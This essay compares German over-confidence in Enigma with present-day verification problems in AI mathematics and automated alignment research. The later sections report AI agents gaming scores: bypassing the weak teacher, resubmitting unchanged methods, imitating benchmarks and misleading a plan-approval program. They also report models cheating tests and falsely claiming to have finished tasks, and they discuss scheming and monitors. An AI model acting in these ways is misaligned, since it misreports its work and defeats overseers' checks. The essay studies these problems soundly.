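Ultra lasted because the Germans kept Enigma in service for more than five years after they first had reason to doubt it. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Bletchley Park worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages in March 1944 and solved the keys for over half of them. A codebreaker who succeeds knows at once because he can read the message, but the cipher's owners notice nothing, since their messages still arrive and decipher correctly. The owners can look for indirect signs, such as enemy aircraft over a secret meeting place, or they can ask someone to attack the cipher. The Germans did both, and learned much more from attacking their own ciphers.

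### The evidence from Poland

After conquering Poland in 1939, the Germans captured a group of Polish cryptanalysts and papers that included decrypts of German messages. *Der Fall WICHER*, which Meyer wrote for the American National Security Agency, tells the story mostly from post-war interrogations. Other captured papers showed surprisingly large salaries for two mathematics students from Poznań. The prisoners said they had broken Enigma, but the Germans could not find out how, because the young mathematicians who knew had escaped.

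The army gave the problem to its new cipher security section, In 7/IV. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, identify three of its first members: Carl Boehm and Friedrich Steinberg, who came from insurance companies, and Hans Pietsch, who came from a mathematical review journal. None of them seems to have worked on ciphers before. They soon saw, as Rejewski had in 1932, that typing each message setting twice was a serious weakness. As a result, the army and air force stopped doing it in May 1940, but the navy continued in several cases until the middle of 1944.

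So the section had found the real weakness and fixed it. The Poles had built two kinds of machine to exploit it, but the Germans doubted that the Poles had ever used it. An attack would have needed either a special machine or a long punched-card operation, and the Germans thought this too great a task for the Poles.

Nobody in Germany saw all the evidence. An army officer kept the Polish papers from Wilhelm Fenner, who ran codebreaking for the armed forces' high command, because the two were on bad terms. Even after the war, Fenner would not accept that the Poles had broken Enigma. In 1943 or 1944, two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg confirmed that their bureau had read Enigma for years, but they could not explain the method. The Germans decided that the break was old and posed no current threat.

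### Why the navy cleared its cipher

The German navy reviewed its ciphers in October 1941. By the usual account, it was alarmed because the British had captured a submarine, U-570, in August, and a British submarine had appeared in September at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats were meeting. The reviewers preferred other explanations and declared Enigma safe. At the time, Hut 8 was breaking the navy's main home-waters key almost every day.

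The evidence in 1943 was stronger. The naval staff checked their U-boat rendezvous and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August. That month, German military intelligence passed on a warning that the Americans were currently reading orders to U-boats. The warning came from an agent in the Navy Department in Washington, whom German intelligence considered its best there. Meyer says that the navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason.

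Some rough arithmetic shows how the staff could take the rendezvous seriously and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose that Allied patrols would have found one rendezvous in four by luck, and that there were five in those nine days. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of their finding all five would be

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

That is about 30 decibans of evidence against coincidence, but it does not help in choosing between a broken cipher, a stolen list of keys and a traitor on the staff, because any of these would have given the Allies the positions. The Allies also tried to send an aircraft to "sight" a U-boat before attacking it, so that the Germans would have an innocent explanation for the attack. They did not always manage this when attacking U-boats at a rendezvous.

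The staff could have tested the radar explanation by radioing orders for a rendezvous that no U-boat would attend. Radar could not have led Allied forces to an empty patch of sea, so their arrival would have meant that someone was reading the orders. Meyer records no such test.

Ratcliff's chapter *Search for Security* finds that German naval investigators used flawed methods, refused to take fairly obvious signs of compromise seriously, and blamed the leaks on agents and, above all, on superior Allied radar. She says that all the German investigations of their own ciphers certified them as secure. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of her book, adds that Germany's wartime code makers accepted that their ciphers had been broken only in 1974, when the British government announced it.

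Meyer thinks the Germans suspected far more than they later admitted. The German navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but concluded that this had required captured or betrayed keys. Both accounts can be right, since the Germans could believe that someone was reading their messages and still trust the machine. Because they suspected betrayal, they investigated people who came near the keys and divided their traffic among more keys so that one theft would expose less. This made more work for Bletchley Park, but the Germans did not change the machine.

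The Germans also moved secret messages off Enigma. Late in 1942 the air force's chief signal officer, General Martini, called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and banned radio for operational orders. General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security late in the war, recommended couriers or the cipher teleprinter for the most secret material. Couriers were safe, and the Germans used them along with radio silence before the Ardennes attack. But Bletchley was reading one of the cipher teleprinters, Tunny, and the Germans never stopped trusting it.

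Meyer suggests that the Germans judged a machine mainly by whether they knew the enemy had captured or read it. He points to another teleprinter machine, the Siemens T52, which Bletchley called Sturgeon. It was much harder to break than Tunny, but after the British captured one in North Africa, the German air force forbade sending secrets on it. Nobody captured a Tunny machine until the war in Europe was over.

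### What the German analysts knew

The German forces had people capable of finding Enigma's weaknesses. One was Otto Buggisch, a mathematician in the army's codebreaking section. Nobody had told him that the Allies had broken Enigma when their interrogators asked him after the war what its weaknesses might be. He said that the right-hand wheel moved too regularly and the other two too seldom, that the machine should have had more than three wheels in use and more than five to choose from, and that operators should have been able to rewire the reflector.

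Weierud and Zabell quote a 1946 American report that says any one of these changes could easily have put Enigma out of reach. That seems too strong, because the German navy had eight wheels to choose from and later added a fourth to its U-boats' machines, and the Allies still broke its keys, though only after long delays. Buggisch was answering a direct question in 1945, so his answer doesn't show how hard he had pressed these points during the war.

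Walter Fricke, an astronomer who designed ciphers for the German army, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack German traffic as they would foreign traffic. Nobody let them see any, so they never learned how operators used the systems. He said that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable in 1942. When the analysts reported this, the army's communications staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with those ciphers and that there was no need to burden the troops with new methods.

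This lack of real traffic explains much of the Germans' confidence in Enigma. The machine had an enormous number of possible keys, and Ratcliff (2003) argues in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* that the Germans trusted such statistics and neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. A count of keys doesn't account for weaknesses such as cillies, the Herivel tip and the daily weather report, but an analyst with a week of intercepts might have noticed them.

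The Germans also misjudged how much effort an enemy would make. They had worked out that reading Enigma would take about thirty messages in depth, and they were sure that any attack would need a large punched-card installation. An Allied prisoner in North Africa then told them that the British and Americans had a very large joint "park" of such equipment, but nobody followed this up. The prisoner had probably heard of Bletchley Park.

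The Germans judged Enigma differently once someone had orders to break it. In 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within a few months he showed that he could break a key with a crib of fifty letters. He received a decoration, and the navy ordered changes to the wheels, but too late. An army war diary of the same year records that "an extensive system of mechanical cryptanalytic aids" could break army Enigma with a depth of four messages. The naval investigators of 1943 had asked how the Allies might have learned a U-boat's position, which had several plausible explanations, whereas Frowein only had to find out whether he could recover a key.

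### The Allied convoy cipher

The British made the same kind of mistake. British, American and Canadian ships used Naval Cypher No. 3 for Atlantic convoys. Operators encoded each message in four-figure groups from a code book, then disguised the groups with figures from a printed table. Traffic was so heavy that many messages used the same stretch of the table, which made the cipher easier to break. The German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, began to read it early in 1942. By the usual account, it was reading up to 80 per cent of the messages it intercepted by the end of the year, sometimes soon enough for U-boats to move into a convoy's path.

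The Admiralty learned mainly from Enigma decrypts that the Germans had broken its cipher. Hut 8 began reading the U-boat key again in December 1942, and some of the signals contained information that could only have come from British messages. The replacement cipher took effect on 10 June 1943, about six months later and well over a year after the Germans had broken the old one. Conclusive evidence took time to emerge, and the Admiralty then had to get new books to every ship and shore station that used the cipher. Meyer says the British changed their naval ciphers "reluctantly".

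The Allies learned of other breaks in a similar way. The British army changed its systems after capturing a German signals intelligence company in North Africa in 1942. The Americans gave their military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine when they discovered that the Germans had been passing the contents of his reports to Rommel. In each case they had direct evidence that the enemy was reading a particular cipher, so they could hardly blame radar or spies.

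The German navy had a similar opportunity. Early in 1943 the B-Dienst was reading the Admiralty's estimates of where the U-boats were. Dönitz's staff checked these estimates and decided that radar and direction-finding could account for nearly all of them. This was a reasonable conclusion, since the Allies had both. Reading the enemy's messages helped a side judge its own ciphers only when the messages revealed how the enemy knew something, and the estimates didn't reveal how the Admiralty had located the U-boats.

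### A reflector that operators could rewire

The German defence that came closest to shutting Bletchley out was a reflector whose wiring the user could change. Enigma's manufacturer told the German army in August 1929 that it could make one, but the army was not interested, partly because its secrecy agreement covered only the plugboard. Ostwald and Weierud (2016), in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector*, found orders for more than 11,000 of these reflectors from 1940 alone. The air force first used the reflector, which Bletchley called Uncle Dick, on 1 January 1944.

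One of its thirteen wires was fixed. The operator could connect the other twenty-four contacts in

23 × 21 × 19 × … × 3 × 1 = 316,234,143,225

ways, which adds 38 bits to the key. A bombe contained copies of a reflector whose wiring the codebreakers knew. If it had to repeat a six-hour run over all sixty wheel orders for each possible wiring, it would need more than 200 million years. The navy's fourth wheel had multiplied the work by only 26.

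The Germans wasted most of this advantage. The air force used the new reflector only for its most sensitive messages, kept the old one for the rest, and printed a single key sheet for both. The codebreakers could use a bombe on an ordinary message to find the wheel order, ring settings and plugboard. After that only the reflector's wiring was unknown, and it was fairly easy to recover. If they had a crib for a message that used the new reflector, and knew where its wheels started, they could trace each cipher letter and its plain letter through the plugboard and wheels to two contacts on the reflector. A wire had to join those two contacts, so each letter of the crib revealed one wire, though often one they already had. If all thirteen wires were equally likely to come up, the codebreakers would need about 27 letters on average to find them all.

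Without a shared key, the problem was much harder. Ostwald and Weierud broke an air force message of 11 March 1945 that used the new reflector, but they started with 242 letters of plain text that Bletchley had already recovered. They used a computer to test 351,520 combinations of wheels and positions, with 602 guesses about the plugboard for each, or about 212 million cases. Codebreakers rarely had a crib that long during the war.

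An American army report written shortly after the war said that universal use of the reflector would have left very few solutions. The codebreakers would then have had too few decrypts to supply new cribs, and eventually the solutions would have stopped altogether. The Americans were developing special machines for this reflector, so the loss might not have been permanent. The argument about cribs is still strong, because Hut 8 had been unable to read U-boat traffic for most of 1942, partly for lack of them.

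Ostwald and Weierud blame the delay of almost four years on conflicting views and a lack of drive. The army also considered rewiring the reflector too much trouble. Another improvement, a wheel with notches that operators could change, was ready for production in February 1943, but according to Meyer the Germans put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. The favourable reviews thus kept a weak machine in use and also removed the reason to hurry with a better one.

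### Thrasher and the keys that nobody broke

Bletchley never broke the teleprinter cipher it called Thrasher, which appeared late in the war. Historians usually identify it as the Siemens T43. Like Tunny, it added key to the message one character at a time, but the key came from a punched tape that operators were supposed to use only once.

If such a tape is random and nobody reuses it, there are no wheels to reconstruct and no depths. The codebreaker also loses his decisive check. A message of r teleprinter characters has 32ʳ, or 2⁵ʳ, possible keys. If German carries about 1.5 bits a character, the redundancy is 3.5 bits, and the number of keys that produce meaningful German is about

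2⁵ʳ × 2^(−3.5r) = 2^(1.5r).

This kind of calculation gave a number far below one for Enigma, but here it gives about 10⁴⁵ for a message of 100 characters, and more for longer messages. A codebreaker who tried every key would find every German text of that length and have no way to tell which one was sent.

The Germans had known the principle of the one-time pad for twenty years, since three of their Foreign Office cryptographers developed one between 1921 and 1923. The difficulty was supply, because both ends of every link needed matching tape as long as all the messages they would ever send combined, and somebody had to deliver it safely. That was practical for a few fixed stations, but hardly for tens of thousands of Enigma machines.

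Ordinary Enigma could also resist attack if people used it carefully, as the Security Police's unbroken key showed. Ratcliff reports that in March 1944 Bletchley solved keys for 62 per cent of air force traffic and 30 per cent of army traffic. Bletchley may have left some of the rest unread because it was not worth the bombe time, so these figures don't measure security alone.

### Which changes answered a suspicion

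The table lists eight of the main changes to Enigma and its use, with what seems to have prompted each.

| Date | Change | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1936 | More plugboard cables | A German analyst, Fritz Menzer, thought there were too few |
| December 1938 | Two more wheels | A plan from 1936 or earlier |
| May 1940 | Message setting typed only once | The inquiry into the Polish papers |
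| February 1942 | Fourth wheel for U-boats | A plan from 1940 or earlier |
| 1942 and 1943 | Code words known only to an officer on each U-boat | Fear of captured keys |
| November 1942 | An end to some routine messages | The British capture of army keys in North Africa |
| January 1944 | Rewirable reflector | Orders placed in 1940 |
| After March 1944 | Special settings for each U-boat | Sinkings at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean |

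Three of the eight measures were responses to a particular compromise, and the code words were a precaution against capture in general. The other four came from long-term planning or the Germans' own analysis, though the Polish discovery may have influenced the army's decision to adopt the reflector, which came within months of it. The fourth wheel was clearly not a response to the review of October 1941, since the navy was already ordering parts for the new machine in September 1940.

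Better secrecy at Bletchley therefore could not have prevented most of these changes. The Germans added the fourth wheel, which did the most damage, simply to improve their equipment.

### When an attack gives confidence

Anyone can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break. Charles Babbage made much the same point in 1864, though people often credit it to the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Erich Hüttenhain, later the best cryptanalyst in the German high command's cipher department, got his job there by sending the military, in 1937, a cipher of his own that Weierud and Zabell call neither novel nor secure.

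The same problem applies to a review that finds nothing. Let b be the chance that a cipher is breakable and q the chance that a review would discover this. If the reviewers report no weakness, the chance that the cipher is breakable becomes

b(1 − q) / (1 − bq).

If b starts at 50 per cent, a review that finds nothing lowers it only to 47 per cent if it would catch one weakness in ten, but to 9 per cent if it would catch nine in ten. Repeating the weak review helps only if each team looks somewhere new. The German inquiries all assumed that no enemy would build machines on the necessary scale, so another favourable report added very little. AI developers who find no fault in their own system face the same calculation, but q is much harder for them to estimate because they may not know what the fault would look like.

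Attacks by the Germans' own analysts improved some ciphers. Hüttenhain and Menzer found in 1937 that they could solve a message on an early version of the Lorenz machine within two days, and the designers then made some of its wheels move irregularly. In 1939 Hüttenhain broke the first T52, which the army thought secure, with a hundred letters of cipher text and no crib. The army's analyst Heinrich Döring showed in 1942 that an improved model could be broken with a text of 1,000 letters. The next model also failed, in 1943, and led to another. Removing a known weakness justified some extra confidence in each new model, but it did not show that the machine was safe. Tutte and his colleagues broke Tunny, the improved Lorenz machine, despite its irregular wheels. The Germans also sent T52 messages over lines through Sweden while their analysts were still finding faults, and the Swedes read that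 traffic for several years.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. In 1941 four able mathematicians in the German army tried to break Typex, the main British cipher machine, and concluded that they could do nothing without the wiring of its wheels. Their failure is some evidence that Typex was secure. But German cryptanalysts told interrogators after the war that Typex must be unreadable because Enigma was, and people who believe that have little reason to keep trying.

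## AI research on problems with a score, including alignment benchmarks

Mathematicians now have a check that is about as good as reading a decrypt. They can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel, starting from basic axioms of logic, rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

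A wrong proof therefore almost never passes. An AI model can make thousands of flawed attempts at a theorem, and they waste only machine time, as wrong Enigma keys did.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which might include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many proofs came with a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain errors.

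The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). For an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness.

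About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

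Those failures matter to anyone judging the unchecked proofs. Suppose the model correctly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, and one in fifty of its failures looked like a success. (The 400 and the one in fifty are invented.) Then 72 of the 472 apparent solutions, or about 15 per cent, would be wrong. A Lean check would remove nearly all of the wrong proofs, but without one, mathematicians have to find them by reading.

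Lean also doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check. Bletchley Park had a similar problem with decrypts, some of which contained only a notice that the morning report was cancelled.

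### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's AI model, Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could check. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out.

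A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of proved mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
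- The community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. A physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, but Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the experts think the proof has held up.

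Nobody has read this proof from end to end, whereas the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their decrypts. People only needed to be sure that the statement being proved was the right one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to check that this statement matches the real problem. The article says that no outsider had reported doing so for the Riemann hypothesis, but the comparison with Mathlib's vetted statement was such a check. It was easy because the problem is famous and experts had already written the statement. For hundreds of new and specialised results, somebody has to write and vet each statement.

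In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper.

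This probably does not invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean check was trusting an argument that Lean had not checked. Bletchley's decrypts had no such gap, because the German text that the codebreakers checked was also what they wanted.

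Hansen also argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. His claim covers every possible text, including the most ambiguous, so it does not rule out translating a particular text correctly, but his examples show that AI systems do get some translations wrong in practice.

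### Nine agents and one number

Some alignment problems also have a score that a computer can calculate, though a good score is much weaker evidence than a Lean check. One is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system smarter than they are. Researchers want the strong model to learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

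Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study published in April, measures success by the "performance gap recovered". Let W be the weak teacher's score on some set of tasks, S the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it, and C the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Then

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of tasks right and the strong model gets 75 per cent when it could reach 80, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. A strong model that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

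Two researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then set nine agents to work, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with a place to run code, a server that returned scores, and a forum for sharing findings with the others. After five days and 800 total hours of work, the agents had reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents worked many more hours than the two researchers, who would have put in 112 hours between them at eight hours a day, but this was still a large improvement at a modest price.

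Anthropic found that giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps badly hurt their performance. Both findings fit Tutte's experience, since he found the period of a Tunny wheel with a method his colleagues were not using.

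The agents developed their best method on chat tasks, and it carried over to new tasks less well than a daily Enigma key did to new messages. It scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding results worse.

Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Nobody could have predicted this result from the figure of 0.97. However, it is weak evidence that such methods cannot work at full scale, because Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple way of scoring.

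A more basic limit is that researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only if they have the correct answers. They need those both to score the model and to find out how well it could have done. People supervising a system smarter than themselves would often lack the answers, and would have to trust that a method that worked on problems with known answers would also work on the problems they face.

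Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It calls the task "crisp" because it has a clear criterion of success, and says that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" tasks that are much harder to verify. It hopes that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision could eventually train agents to judge progress on fuzzy tasks. Anthropic also suggests that if agents can produce ideas cheaply, the bottleneck may become evaluating them.

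### Ten failures with public benchmarks

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one processor and submitted it for scoring. It then looked at the results on a shared leaderboard and tried again. Before each training run, it had to write a short paper describing the method, which it could not change after seeing the result.

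The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks gets 0.4, while one that closes 90, 30 and 0 per cent gets 0, though both close 40 per cent on average. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

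The researchers kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden scores to pick one method for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. The chosen method did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

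Several imperfect tests from different sources together gave considerably better evidence than a single score, much as a few weak matches between messages could add up to a strong one in Banburismus. When the AI agents had only one benchmark to work on, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

The gains were not always large, however, and a model can become significantly less sycophantic while still being sycophantic most of the time. In a few single runs on sycophancy that tested parts of the set-up, the complete system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

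### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see how each attempt scored and try again, while the people could not revise an idea after submitting it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test for damage to other abilities. Someone who saw such a result could often have tried a gentler version the next day.

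The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and only noise made their scores differ, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The best human idea was also a maximum, but of only about four ideas per failure, so the same calculation puts it about one standard deviation too high. If the noise had a standard deviation of two points, it alone would give the agents a lead of about three points. The Newmanry had the same problem with the best of 1,271 wheel settings, and the remedy is also the same, to test the winner on something that played no part in choosing it. The hidden benchmarks tested in this way whether the methods work, but not whether they are better than what people could do.

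Human guidance did not seem to help the agents either. The researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the April study, where different starting points helped a good deal. One possible reason is that the August agents began with a survey of published methods, which may already work well for well-known failures. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals used the same basic technique. The agents were mostly refining a known approach, which is the kind of work that Hut 6's growth had helped it to do.

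The study also includes an early trial on a more powerful model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, spent about 60 hours devising training data for it and raised its alignment score on Petri to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. In this trial, though, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The unfinished version had also already received some training with alignment-relevant data.

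### Gamed scores

In both studies, some agents got high scores without doing the research. Anthropic says that in April it detected and disqualified several such entries. In some of them, the agent had bypassed the weak teacher. The strong model's answers were accurate, so the score was correct, but it no longer measured anything about supervision.

Alignment researchers use a score as evidence about another situation, so they have to know how an agent achieved it as well as how high it is. Codebreakers did not have this problem, since a message that Hut 8 read with captured keys was as genuine as one it read by analysis.

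In August the researchers used another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent, which they excluded. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or misled the program that had to approve their plans. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. The 2.4 per cent counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to evade detection.

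Even a small amount of cheating can make a score hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that one model's time horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Choosing between these figures requires a judgement about what the measurement is for.

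### What could pass and still be wrong

If a setting turned an Enigma message of ordinary length into readable German, it was almost certainly correct. When a Lean proof passes the checker, the main danger is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. A training method can get a high alignment score by luck, by cheating, or because it happens to suit the benchmarks. Repeated runs, monitoring and hidden tests, respectively, reduce these risks. Even then, the model may behave badly in situations that no benchmark covers, so a high score is more like a bombe stop, a possible setting that still had to be checked, than a decrypted message.

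The August study appeared as a blog post and a paper, which differ on how conclusive the benchmarks are. The blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper drops "Reliably" from the title, adds "Well-characterized", and says only that fixes are judged on benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. The paper's cautious wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and another AI model, which can also make mistakes, grades the answers on some of them. The paper also calls the benchmarks proxies for how a model would misbehave in use.

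Chen and colleagues expect testing time to be one of two difficulties when agents move beyond well-known failures. If each test takes half an hour, five agents can get through 150 methods in 15 hours of training. If a failure shows up only after a model has worked for three days, the same 150 tests would take 90 days. A crash programme could shorten this by buying more computers, as Bletchley Park did with bombes.

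Some failures also have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in earlier models to study. No matter how many agents work on such a failure, they have no score to raise. The researchers suggest training a model to forecast these failures from those of earlier models, and turning the first few examples of a new failure into a test. Either approach would help only if a person or another model could recognise the failure when it appeared.

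## Judging whether an AI system is aligned

Developers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI system is aligned by giving it a real chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, start from this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that a research programme that relies on AI agents could lead its managers to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them.

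### Errors without sabotage

The proposed programme works in steps. People and an existing system, Agent 0, study a slightly more capable one, Agent 1, and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy Agent 1 and use it to help assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the work at each step, until the systems being assessed are far more capable than humans.

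Since the researchers cannot measure alignment directly, they measure proxies, such as a model's honesty in staged conversations, the behaviour of weaker models, or patterns in a system's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much evidence each result gives about what the real system will do, and combine the results into one probability even though many of them share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks, so errors will get through whether people or agents do the work.

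Other sciences have the same trouble and usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a scheming system before later research revealed the error.

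Agents' errors may also be harder to find than people's. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents can make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system taking it. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, and they can produce research faster than anyone can review it carefully.

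Agents already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But somebody caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They worry about what happens as the work becomes harder to check, though they don't measure how fast that will happen.

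They set aside the possibility that everyone does their best and finds no way to align the next system. That outcome would be less dangerous, because the developers would know they had failed. Hut 8 was in this position for most of 1942, when it knew it could not read the U-boats' messages.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument uses a distinction that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gives another example of a fuzzy task, judging whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions.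 He says developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but the questions will eventually become too hard.

Some tasks are easy to check even though success is hard to define. Few people could say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can see whether it does. Bletchley Park's final check, reading the decrypt, was similar. It worked without a precise test because people who read German were almost never wrong about whether a long text was German.

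Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Work that looks crisp can contain such tasks. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to stage a situation, how to interpret what the model did, and what to report. Each decision may be small, but together they affect whether the experiment supports the claim in its title.

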